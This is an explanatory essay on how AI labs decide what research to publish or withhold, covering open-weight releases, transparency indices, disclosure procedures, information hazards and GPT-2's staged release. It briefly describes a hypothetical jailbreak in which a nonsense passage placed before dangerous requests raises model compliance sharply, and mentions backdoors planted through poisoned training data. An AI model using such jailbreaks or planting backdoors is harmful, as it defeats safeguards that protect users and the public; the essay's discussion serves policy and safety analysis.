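# Openness and Withholding in AI Research: What Labs Publish, What They Keep Back, and Who Checks

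## How AI research came to be published, and then partly withheld

An AI lab is a company or institute that develops the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the 2010s, such labs published much of their research, as university departments do. As of December 2026, a lab typically publishes papers, some code and a long safety report with each major new model, but withholds how it built the model and sometimes findings it considers dangerous.

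### What a lab produces

A lab's main product is a trained model. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at its task, such as predicting the next word of a text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the weights as the part of a model that turns an input into an output, so whoever has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it for their own purposes. A lab that posts the weights for anyone to download has released an open-weight model. A closed model stays under its developer's control, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a programming interface, if at all. The models behind ChatGPT are closed in this sense, although many people use them.

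Labs also produce ideas, code, data, test results and records of incidents, and they publish each differently. They present ideas in papers, at conferences or on preprint servers (public archives for work that no journal has yet reviewed). They release code in online repositories under a licence. They sometimes post training data for download, and sometimes describe it in only a sentence or two. Test results appear mostly in the system card, the report that a lab publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. Labs are least consistent in how they report incidents, which they record in their own notes of break-ins, misuse and unintended model behaviour. A lab may write a blog post about an incident, give it a paragraph in a system card, or not disclose it.

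Having one of these items seldom makes up for lacking the others. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that it is often hard to rebuild a system from a paper alone, because the results depend on finely tuned settings and on the computers used. Anyone with the weights can run a model, but without the training data it is harder to explain its answers. CSET therefore treats openness as a matter of degree. It calls a model "open-source" only if its licence meets the ten formal criteria that apply to software. Llama 2's licence did not meet them, although Meta had put the weights online.

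Researchers also sort the work by its aim. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to measure that harm, while capability research is meant to make them able to do more. This matters for publishing because a lab may promise to keep sharing its safety results while it says less about everything else.

### Why labs published in the 2010s

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom found that most leading developers worked with "a high but not maximal degree of openness". Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest work at conferences and posted it on preprint servers, sometimes releasing the code as well. Companies whose work was closer to products were already more secretive.

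AI companies published their research partly out of academic habit. Universities have a strong culture of sharing, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "communist norm", and AI researchers moved easily between campus and company. Companies also published to attract recruits. Researchers make their names by publishing, and the ablest young ones have the most to gain from it, so they preferred employers who let them publish. Bostrom observed that this gave companies a non-altruistic reason to be open. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and its first research director, wrote in a private email in 2016 that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", according to the fuller text that VentureBeat printed.

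Companies also gained from giving their tools away. Google released TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning systems, in 2015, and outsiders who learned to use it could improve it and later come to work on it. Bostrom draws a comparison with a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore and profits from its own deposits even if every rival copies the technique. Similarly, a company with large stores of data and many computers could profit from a better algorithm even if its rivals used it too, and it would usually have a head start because copying takes time.

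These incentives were strong as long as the research itself was not for sale. Once a company could charge for access to a model, the method for building it was worth far more as a secret, because a rival who knew the method could sell much the same product.

### OpenAI's policy, from 2015 to 2026

The change is easiest to follow at OpenAI, whose leaders kept restating their policy in writing.

In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit with no need to earn a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. On an early "About" page, from when it had a staff of 60, OpenAI said it would not "keep information private for private benefit", but expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private for safety reasons.

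By 2016, OpenAI's leaders privately expected to share less of their work in future. When Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued the company, OpenAI (2024) published an email that Sutskever had sent him that year. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". In its tax filing for 2016, OpenAI still said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI dropped those words in 2018.

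OpenAI also published its charter, a statement of principles, that year. Clark (2018), testifying to the US House of Representatives for OpenAI on 18 April, described it as recently published. In the charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research, but that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. The charter gives no commercial reason for withholding research. By OpenAI's later account, however, its leaders had realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing, and had decided late that year to create a for-profit entity.

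In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full weights of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. Its chief executive, Altman (2026), now calls that worry misplaced in *Our principles*. The company broke further with open publication when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, and that it was trained on public and licensed data and then with human feedback. OpenAI also reported scores on dozens of exams, attached a system card on risks from bias to cybersecurity, and released the code of its testing framework. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". One chart compared GPT-4's performance with a prediction OpenAI had made from much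 smaller models, but it gave computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers could see how accurate the prediction was but not how much computing GPT-4 had used.

According to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, Sutskever attributed the secrecy primarily to "a competitive environment" and expected safety to become an important reason later, as models became more capable. If that account is right, OpenAI was now keeping information private for private benefit, which its early "About" page had ruled out. A defender could answer that the revenue paid for the mission, so the benefit was not purely private, but then the old pledge would have excluded almost nothing.

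Since then, labs have moved in both directions. Google DeepMind tightened its rules on what its researchers may publish. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported that Altman conceded early in 2025 that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model. That August OpenAI published the weights of a model named gpt-oss-120b, but withheld those of GPT-5, a more capable model it released two days later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives gpt-oss-120b 140.8 points and GPT-5 150.0 on its index of overall capability.

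Altman's principles of April 2026 do not commit OpenAI to publishing research. He promises wide access to AI tools, and transparency about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. He also foresees periods when the company may have to give up some of its users' "empowerment" for "resilience", meaning society's ability to cope with new risks. In 2026, labs did restrict some of their strongest models to selected users.

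### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models are closed, and the leading labs hold stronger ones that they have not released, which makes it harder to say how far behind open-weight models are. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, caution that the leading closed labs sometimes withhold their most capable models "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons", so comparing public models probably understates the gap.

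For the public models, analysts measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, came out five months earlier. Edwards and Emberson put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. More recent estimates are similar. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, estimated two to five months in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

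Other tests give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well on cybersecurity as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The estimates differ largely because they use different tests and models. The cyber figure matters more for misuse, since an average over many skills can hide a wider gap in the dangerous ones.

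Chinese developers lead the open-weight field on these measures and in popularity. According to the Hugging Face report, they made most of the platform's most-liked open models. American companies still publish weights, but seldom for their best systems. Google DeepMind released the weights of Gemma 4, a comparatively small model, in April 2026 and kept its Gemini models closed. Meta, once the most prominent American publisher of weights, released its Muse Spark model the same month only through a programming interface.

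### Three reasons for withholding

Labs and their defenders justify withholding by citing misuse, racing and commercial advantage. People often conflate these reasons, as the GPT-4 report does.

The plainest reason for withholding is misuse. CSET notes that a developer who has released a model's weights cannot recall them or control who uses them. Users can remove the safety features and use the model for scams, disinformation or hacking. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) relays an interview with The Verge in which Sutskever said that at some point it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with such models. He called OpenAI's earlier belief in open-sourcing flatly wrong. The argument is much stronger for withholding weights and working attack code, which help a criminal directly, than for withholding the number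 of chips that went into GPT-4, which is mainly of interest to other labs.

Bostrom feared that openness about source code, scientific insights and possibly capabilities would intensify the race between labs. A lab two years ahead of the rest can spend a year making its system safe and still finish first. If it has published its methods, its lead may be only a few weeks, and any precaution that takes time or reduces performance could make it lose. Its rivals face the same choice, so all of them have a motive to skip the precaution. Bostrom did not extend this worry to safety techniques or a lab's goals, where he thought openness was plausibly good for both present and future generations. In its charter, OpenAI shared the fear of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to success first, but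 it did not connect the danger with publishing.

Labs also withhold their methods for commercial advantage, because a rival that learns them can copy the product without paying for the research. Sutskever told The Verge that there were "many, many companies who want to do the same thing". Mollman suggests that legal exposure is a related motive, since a lab that describes its training data in detail may give copyright holders evidence against it. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its data, he did not reply.

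A lab may withhold research to avoid speeding up a race or to protect its commercial advantage. These reasons are easy to confuse because both involve keeping something from rivals, and a phrase like "the competitive landscape" can refer to either. If the racing argument is right, withholding benefits the public by making the race slower and more careful, whereas commercial secrecy protects the lab's income whether or not it makes anyone safer. Even OpenAI's leaders disagreed about which reason came first. Sutskever named competition, while Altman, according to The Decoder, named safety as the main reason for the company's retreat from open releases.

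## Openness and transparency are different things

Someone who calls a lab secretive may mean that it no longer gives its work away, or that outsiders can't tell what it is doing. A lab can address either complaint without addressing the other.

Openness is the release of research products, such as papers, code, data and weights, for anyone to use. Transparency means that the people a lab affects can learn what they need to judge its conduct and respond to it. One can measure a lab's openness by listing what it has released. Transparency is harder to measure because it depends on who is asking and what they have to decide. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters to patients needs to know how often the model invents facts, and it cannot learn that by inspecting the weights. Transparency also depends on timing. If a model leaks a patient's records and the lab admits it two years later,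 the patient can judge the lab but can no longer do much about the leak.

The findings in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) are a good reason to distinguish openness from transparency. Researchers often treat the words as synonyms, and the paper itself refers to "model transparency (also called openness)". It calls a language model fully transparent when its developer has published the weights, the training data and the pipeline, meaning the code and documentation behind the model. But someone who downloads all three still cannot confirm that the weights came from that data and pipeline. A second training run on the same data produces different weights, and very few organisations could afford one. A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, by adding a few documents to a dataset too large for anyone to inspect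 properly. If someone did find the trigger, the developer could blame whoever wrote the web pages it had collected. Open-source software is easier to check, because a user can rebuild a program from the published code and compare the result with the distributed version.

Publishing everything still helps. Users can search the data for test questions, read the code and retrain part of the model as a rough check. But this takes skill and money, and Zingg and colleagues conclude that users must still trust the developer to a significant degree.

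The heads of labs tend to mean something narrower by transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. A lab could do all of that without releasing any code. The definition suits Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed, but that does not make it wrong, since someone harmed by a model has more use for the incident report than for the weights.

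### The dimensions of openness

Bostrom called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and he considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. As an extreme example, he imagined a lab that kept webcams and microphones on at all times, so that outsiders could listen to its research conversations and management meetings.

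He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term. His long-term judgements, which concern AI powerful enough to escape its developers' control, depend on the kind of openness. He was surest about safety techniques, where he called openness "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else. He argued that people can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because abilities give more objective feedback. A developer who overrates a system's safety may not find out until something goes wrong, so outside reviewers have more to add about safety.

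Bostrom also welcomed openness about goals, values and governance. Such openness favours projects with widely shared goals, and rivals who expect to benefit from another lab's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it.

Bostrom found openness about capabilities harder to judge. If labs disclose what their systems can do and what they expect next, governments and others can prepare. A government can also see more easily when to take over a leading project, which may or may not be good. But disclosure may also spur rivals on. He cites a simple mathematical model in which the race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about one another's capabilities, even if they learn nothing about design.

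Bostrom's answer for science and source code depends on timing. Most of what a lab publishes years before the decisive stage would have spread by then anyway, so publishing it early has little effect, but publishing close to that stage could tighten the race. A lab might therefore start open and close later, roughly as OpenAI did. But Bostrom noted that if a lab can reverse its openness whenever it likes, nobody can rely on that openness as a promise to share the benefits of AI. He treated data much like code, with the added problem of privacy, and thought that many datasets mattered only to one application. That last view is now outdated. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves language models, which gives rivals a reason to want it.

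Capabilities and goals differ from the other items in Bostrom's list because a lab that shares them becomes more transparent without releasing anything that others could run or build into a product. Krakovna made nearly the same distinction in 2016, between technical information, such as papers, data and code, and strategic information, such as goals, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. She added that a lab could split a single program in a similar way. It could publish the code for the objective, which specifies what the system should achieve, and withhold the optimisation code that makes the system good at achieving it. People could then check whether the objective reflected the public's values. Today's language models have no single readable objective, but a lab can do something similar by publishing the rules of behaviour that it trains a model to follow.

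### Open but opaque, closed but transparent

Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee that a company is transparent about the model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 criteria worth one point each. The criteria cover the data and computing behind a company's main model, the model's properties and tests, and its use after release. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 per cent of the time, and the companies could contest the results. The table sorts some of the companies by how they released their model and by their score.

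| | Discloses much | Discloses little |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | IBM, Granite 3.3 (95); AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 (66) | DeepSeek, R1 (32); Alibaba, Qwen 3 (26) |
| Closed weights | Writer, Palmyra X5 (about 73) | xAI, Grok 3 (14); Midjourney, V7 (14) |

IBM let anyone download Granite 3.3 and earned the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training methods but not its training data (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). It earned about a third as many points as IBM. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, offers Palmyra X5 only through a programming interface, yet it earned more than twice as many points as DeepSeek. Midjourney also keeps its image model closed, and it met none of the index's 34 criteria on data, computing and other inputs.

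Openness and transparency tend to go together. Stanford CRFM's public summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that the five companies with open weights outscored the eight with closed weights in every area, but that openness "isn't sufficient for" transparency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the previous year's scores.

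Part of the correlation comes from the scoring. Some criteria reward openness directly, such as releasing the code that others would need to repeat a company's tests. Participation also affects the comparison. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer prepared reports for the researchers, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney did not, so the researchers had to rely on public information for those four. Participation does not explain all the differences in scores, though. Meta submitted a report on Llama 4, an open-weight model, and Meta's score still fell by 29 points from the year before. The criteria had become stricter, but Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer.

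A company's customers may affect its transparency as much as its release policy does. The three top scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which can refuse to buy from a supplier that does not answer their questions.

The index is only a rough measure of transparency as defined here. A company earns one point for disclosing its organisation chart and one for disclosing major security incidents, though the incidents matter far more to most people. It also earns points for disclosures that no one has verified.

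Releasing weights can draw attention away from what a company keeps back. Smith and colleagues describe "open-washing", in which a company tries to influence regulators or customers by marketing a system as open while withholding the parts outsiders would need to scrutinise it. None of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. Some developers publish everything, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, but such projects typically get less attention and use than large companies' models.

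### The central argument

If a lab can be transparent without being open, then withholding research need not make it opaque. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Transparency requires that those affected by a lab can learn what they need to judge its conduct and respond to it, and it requires no more than that.
2. What would help an attacker or a racing rival is mostly different information.
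3. The lab can publish what those affected need, and have someone they trust check the rest.
4. So a lab can be transparent while withholding research.

People who accept this definition of transparency can still disagree about what the public needs. Amodei's answer is a list of procedures, tests and incidents. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks for more. She quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI will be "extremely transparent" and replies that labs could start immediately by publishing how much computing they used to train each model. Any answer should probably include a list of what the lab is withholding and why, since people cannot respond to omissions they do not know about.

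The claim that attackers and rivals mostly want different information from the public is plausible at the extremes. Zingg and colleagues found that attackers gain most from a model's weights, but also benefit from data and pipelines. Few members of the public could use any of these. Learning who approved a model's release, or how often users have misused it, wouldn't help anyone write better malware. Bostrom likewise thought that society could plan for AI if it knew projects' plans and capabilities, even without the technical details.

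Both groups want some of the same information. One example is the amount of computing used to train a model. This would help outsiders see how fast the labs are scaling up, but OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Another example is detailed knowledge of a model's capabilities. The more such items there are, the more often a lab has to choose between informing the public and denying help to someone else.

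The argument includes a premise about a trusted checker because the public sometimes needs to know whether a statement about secret material is true. For example, a lab might report that its unreleased model gave novices no useful help in making a pathogen. The evidence for that is the test questions and the model's answers, which the lab has good reason to keep secret. An outside assessor could read them and tell the public whether the report is accurate.

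*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares this with the drug industry. Drug companies do not publish how they synthesise a medicine, but they do publish trial protocols, side-effect data and statistical analysis plans. The comparison supports the argument partly because regulators can inspect the manufacturing details that the public never sees, so AI labs would need similar regulators.

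A checker does not remove the need for trust. Zingg and colleagues show this with attested training, in which a secure part of a computer runs the training and the processor's manufacturer typically vouches for it. The user then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the developer. So far the method has worked only for small models and for adjusting existing ones.

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that withholding and transparency can go together, not that they do at any existing lab. It also gives no reason to withhold anything. A lab could meet all the argument's conditions and still keep back results that would harm nobody if published.

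### Three objections

The lab chooses what to withhold, and it has money and reputation at stake. It could call an embarrassing test result dangerous, and outsiders who cannot see the result would struggle to dispute that. Krakovna thought it "rather difficult to verify" how much technical information a company was sharing. A trusted checker addresses this problem only if someone other than the lab decides what the checker sees.

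Another objection is that even announcing a finding helps rivals, because a rival who hears that a method works knows that the search for it is worth funding. If that knowledge is most of what the rival needed, the same announcement informs the public and helps the rival. This casts doubt on the premise that the public and rivals need mostly different information.

Finally, outsiders cannot replicate evidence that a lab has not published. Scientists ordinarily accept a result because others can repeat the work, but they have to take a checker's report on trust. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many test results but often don't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce those results.

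Publication does not guarantee replication either. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten published papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act compatibly with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and only one person read the papers. Only one paper met his standard for disclosure, so the pilot cannot show whether fuller publication would have led others to check the work.

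### A ladder of disclosure

Navaie also proposes a procedure for withholding information, as part of a code of eight principles for safety research. Researchers would publish their code, data and methods by default. Where that would be dangerous or expose trade secrets, they could use a four-level "disclosure ladder", which separates transparency about evidence from transparency about capability. Evidence means how the researchers tested a claim, what they found and how sure they are. Capability covers the weights, prompts or attack details that would let a reader do the dangerous thing.

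A hypothetical finding shows how the levels differ. Suppose researchers at a lab discover that chat models will answer requests they would normally refuse if a certain kind of nonsense passage is pasted in front. The researchers try 500 dangerous requests on models from four labs. The models comply with 2 per cent of the requests without the passage and 70 per cent with it.

- L0, public: the lab posts the passages, the program that generates them, the 500 requests, the scoring code and the results, with a summary of what remains uncertain. Anyone can repeat the experiment, and anyone can use the passages the same evening.
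- L1, public with redactions: the lab still publishes both percentages and explains how it chose the requests and graded the answers. It blacks out the passages, removes the program and records its reasons. Readers learn how serious the weakness is but cannot confirm it.
- L2, controlled access: the public gets the redacted paper, and vetted outsiders get the passages and the program on agreed terms. An outside team can rerun the test and publish whether it also finds 70 per cent.
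- L3, delayed release: the lab announces that it has found a weakness in several labs' models and explains why it is holding back the details. It releases them later, once the risk has fallen or the labs have a defence.

From L0 to L2, the public still gets most of the evidence, and the levels differ in who can get the means of attack. L3 sets when people learn something. If a lab used L3 alone, everyone, including potential checkers, would have to take its word until the release. The central argument requires someone trusted to check the withheld part. L2 meets this requirement, but L3 meets it only if the lab also gives a trusted checker early access.

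A defence might also never arrive. Zingg and colleagues argue that there is no simple and robust way to patch a language model, and nobody can make people who run a downloaded model themselves use a filter. If one of the four labs in the example had released its weights, there might never be a right time to publish the passages.

Navaie recognised that such exceptions could become a cover for selective secrecy unless there were rules about who decides. He would have each one approved by a committee of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study and at least one outside expert. The committee would write down who could misuse the material, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level they had chosen and when they would reconsider. A public log would record the decision. The entry for the invented finding might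 list the level (L2), the material withheld (the attack passages and generating program), a review in six months and the members' names. Critics could challenge the entry, and a second committee with at least half its members new would review it.

The weak point is Navaie's allowance for companies. Where the expertise is proprietary, a lab's own safety team may take the outside expert's place. He requires a named external reviewer only for weightier claims, such as that a method reduces catastrophic risk or that a model is fit to release. For lesser claims, the lab could employ every member of the committee. The invented finding might well count as a lesser claim, since it reports a weakness rather than a safety improvement.

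Navaie presents the code as a proposal that still needs trials. He has tested only whether readers can apply its scoring rules consistently. The test used eight papers, and a second person also scored three of them. He does not expect labs to adopt the code one by one, because the first to do so would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. He looks instead to conferences, funders and regulators to require it.

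## When publishing a result does more harm than good

Navaie's committee, like any lab that withholds research to prevent misuse, would have to judge whether a finding is dangerous enough to hold back. This is hard because the same facts often help both people who would cause harm and people who would prevent it.

### Information hazards and dual-use findings

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise without details, because a skilled developer may be able to work them out after learning that something is possible. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts, because there are countless ways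 to do harm and pointing out a promising one saves an adversary a long search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Al-Qaeda, which began a bioweapons programme because American officials seemed so worried about one. Secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

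Bostrom's list also includes the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's intellectual property. A lab could therefore correctly call its training method an information hazard even if publishing it would endanger only the lab, so the term doesn't establish whether secrecy serves the public.

A dual-use finding helps both protection and attack, or both safety and capability. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the paper might have helped someone make a smallpox virus that resists the vaccine. The paper also warned health authorities that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates dangerous biological information from harmless information.

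### What each side gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes comparing how much a publication adds to attackers' ability to do harm with how much it adds to defenders' ability to prevent it. This comparison leaves out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a paper may be worth publishing even if it makes misuse somewhat worse.

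Publishing a result helps attackers less if they could discover it themselves or get it from one another, and the same is true of defenders. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one to fix, but adds little when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what they would want the whole field to do. They would exclude the common argument that another group will soon publish the same result, since every group could make it.

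Attackers must also be able to use what they read, which means noticing the paper, understanding it and obtaining whatever else the attack requires. Knowledge meant for one side is sometimes easy to convert for the other. For example, a detector's design shows how to evade it. In other cases the conversion is not easy, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help someone build a bomb shelter.

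The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in it depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight helps expert groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. This partly supports the premise that attackers and the public need mostly different information, because a lab can hold back the parts that help attackers most and still describe the risk.

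The number of attackers matters as well as their skill. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, a lab can share easily discovered dangers widely, because those attackers probably know them already. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easily discovered danger can be worth hiding.

Publishing a weakness helps defenders only if they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether one exists, and how readily it would spread. A weakness may lie so deep in a system that no small change removes it, or an attack may overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution may spread slowly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which owners would have to do one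 building at a time.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that 40 criminal groups could exploit a weakness if they read about it, that four of them would find it on their own, and that each group exploiting it would cause $100,000 of damage a week. If the lab that discovered the weakness stays silent, nobody fixes it for a year, and the four groups cause 4 × 52 × $100,000, or $20.8 million, of damage. If the lab publishes, all 40 groups start at once and continue until there is a fix, which for simplicity reaches every user on the same day.

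| Finding | Damage if the lab stays silent | Damage if the lab publishes | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, patched in 3 weeks | $20.8 million | 40 groups for 3 weeks: $12 million | $8.8 million less damage |
| Weakness with no fix that year | $20.8 million | 40 groups for 52 weeks: $208 million | $187.2 million more damage |

Publishing reduces the damage from the software flaw but increases the damage from the other weakness, even though the attackers are the same. Publishing reduces damage only if a fix takes less than 5.2 weeks, because in that time 40 groups do as much damage as four groups do in a year. If defenders could reduce the damage but not end it, they would have to prevent 90 per cent of it for publishing to do no more damage than withholding.

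The answer also depends on what attackers already know. If 30 of the 40 groups would find the weakness on their own, silence costs $156 million, and publishing a weakness that nobody can fix adds $52 million. Publication would then do more harm than silence only if a fix took more than 39 weeks.

For the software flaw, telling the software's maker privately and publishing once everyone has the patch is better than either staying silent or publishing immediately. Then only the four groups have time to exploit the flaw, and the damage falls to $1.2 million. This is called coordinated disclosure, and it is the usual practice in computer security. It does not help with a weakness that has no fix, because the private stage would never end.

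### Why the habits of computer security may not carry over

Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing software flaws often improves security. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates spread it. Attackers also find many flaws without help. AI researchers borrowed arguments from computer security. Grover, for example, was built to write fake news so that others could study the threat. Its developers released the code and later the weights, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to understand the attack.

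Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's useful habit of recognising one another by voice. It is also unclear whom to warn. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and others working on AI, points out that a software flaw usually has an owner, who can be told about it, whereas realistic fake video exploits human eyesight. Finding the people who could help may require announcing that the technique exists.

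Automatic detection only partly solves the problem of AI-generated fakes. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles that their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. A detector for fake voices might require a company to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. When the defenders are large technology companies, they learn less from publication because they employ many researchers who could discover the attack themselves.

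Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reason from general features of the field and do not measure how often this happens. The risk also varies from one finding to another. A lab can add a filter to a closed model for every user at once, but not to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so publishing the same weakness may be fairly safe if it affects a closed model and dangerous if it affects an open-weight one.

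AI is also changing what attackers could discover for themselves. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating scientific ideas to approach zero, while physical experiments stay expensive. If they are right, withholding an idea alone will do less and less to hinder attackers, though withholding results that took expensive laboratory work could still hinder them.

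### The unilateralist's curse

If ten teams find the same dangerous result and nine keep it quiet, their caution achieves little once the tenth publishes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when every team cares only about the common good. Each team estimates the value of publishing imperfectly, and the team with the highest estimate decides whether the result comes out.

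In their model, publication has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each team's estimate is V plus a random error, and the team publishes if its estimate is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V is negative, a single team publishes with probability p = 1 − F(−V). If N teams judge independently, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

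For example, suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single team would wrongly publish about 16 per cent of the time. With four teams, the probability that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is about 82 per cent. The probability rises because there are more chances for one team to be too optimistic, even though no team has become more reckless.

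Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They might pool their evidence, though discussing a dangerous finding can itself spread it. Teams that cannot talk to each other could require a higher estimated value before publishing. In one version of the model, the best threshold is zero for a single team, 0.54 for two teams and 1 for four. Teams could also defer to a majority vote or a shared rule. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

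Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a difficult case for this proposal. The papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most people with access to them would probably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that it might be right to include outsiders in the vote, and that people may remember lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong.

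The choice of voters would matter for AI too. A vote among the labs able to produce a finding would leave out those that had abandoned the research as too dangerous, as well as everyone the finding might harm. If each voter had a veto, the most pessimistic one could block publication, and the group would withhold too much. The model also applies only to labs with good intentions, so it does not cover a lab that profits from secrecy or publicity.

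### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to impersonate others or produce fake news, spam and abuse. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that others could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that researchers would use the time to discuss the risks.

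In May, OpenAI adopted staged release, which means releasing a model or result in steps, with time between them to watch for harm. It released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months:

- February: a model with 124 million weights, a paper and code for generating text.
- May: a model with 355 million weights, and samples of text from all four sizes for research on detection. Selected partners received the two larger models.
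- August: a model with 774 million weights, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations.
- November: the full model, and a program for detecting its output.

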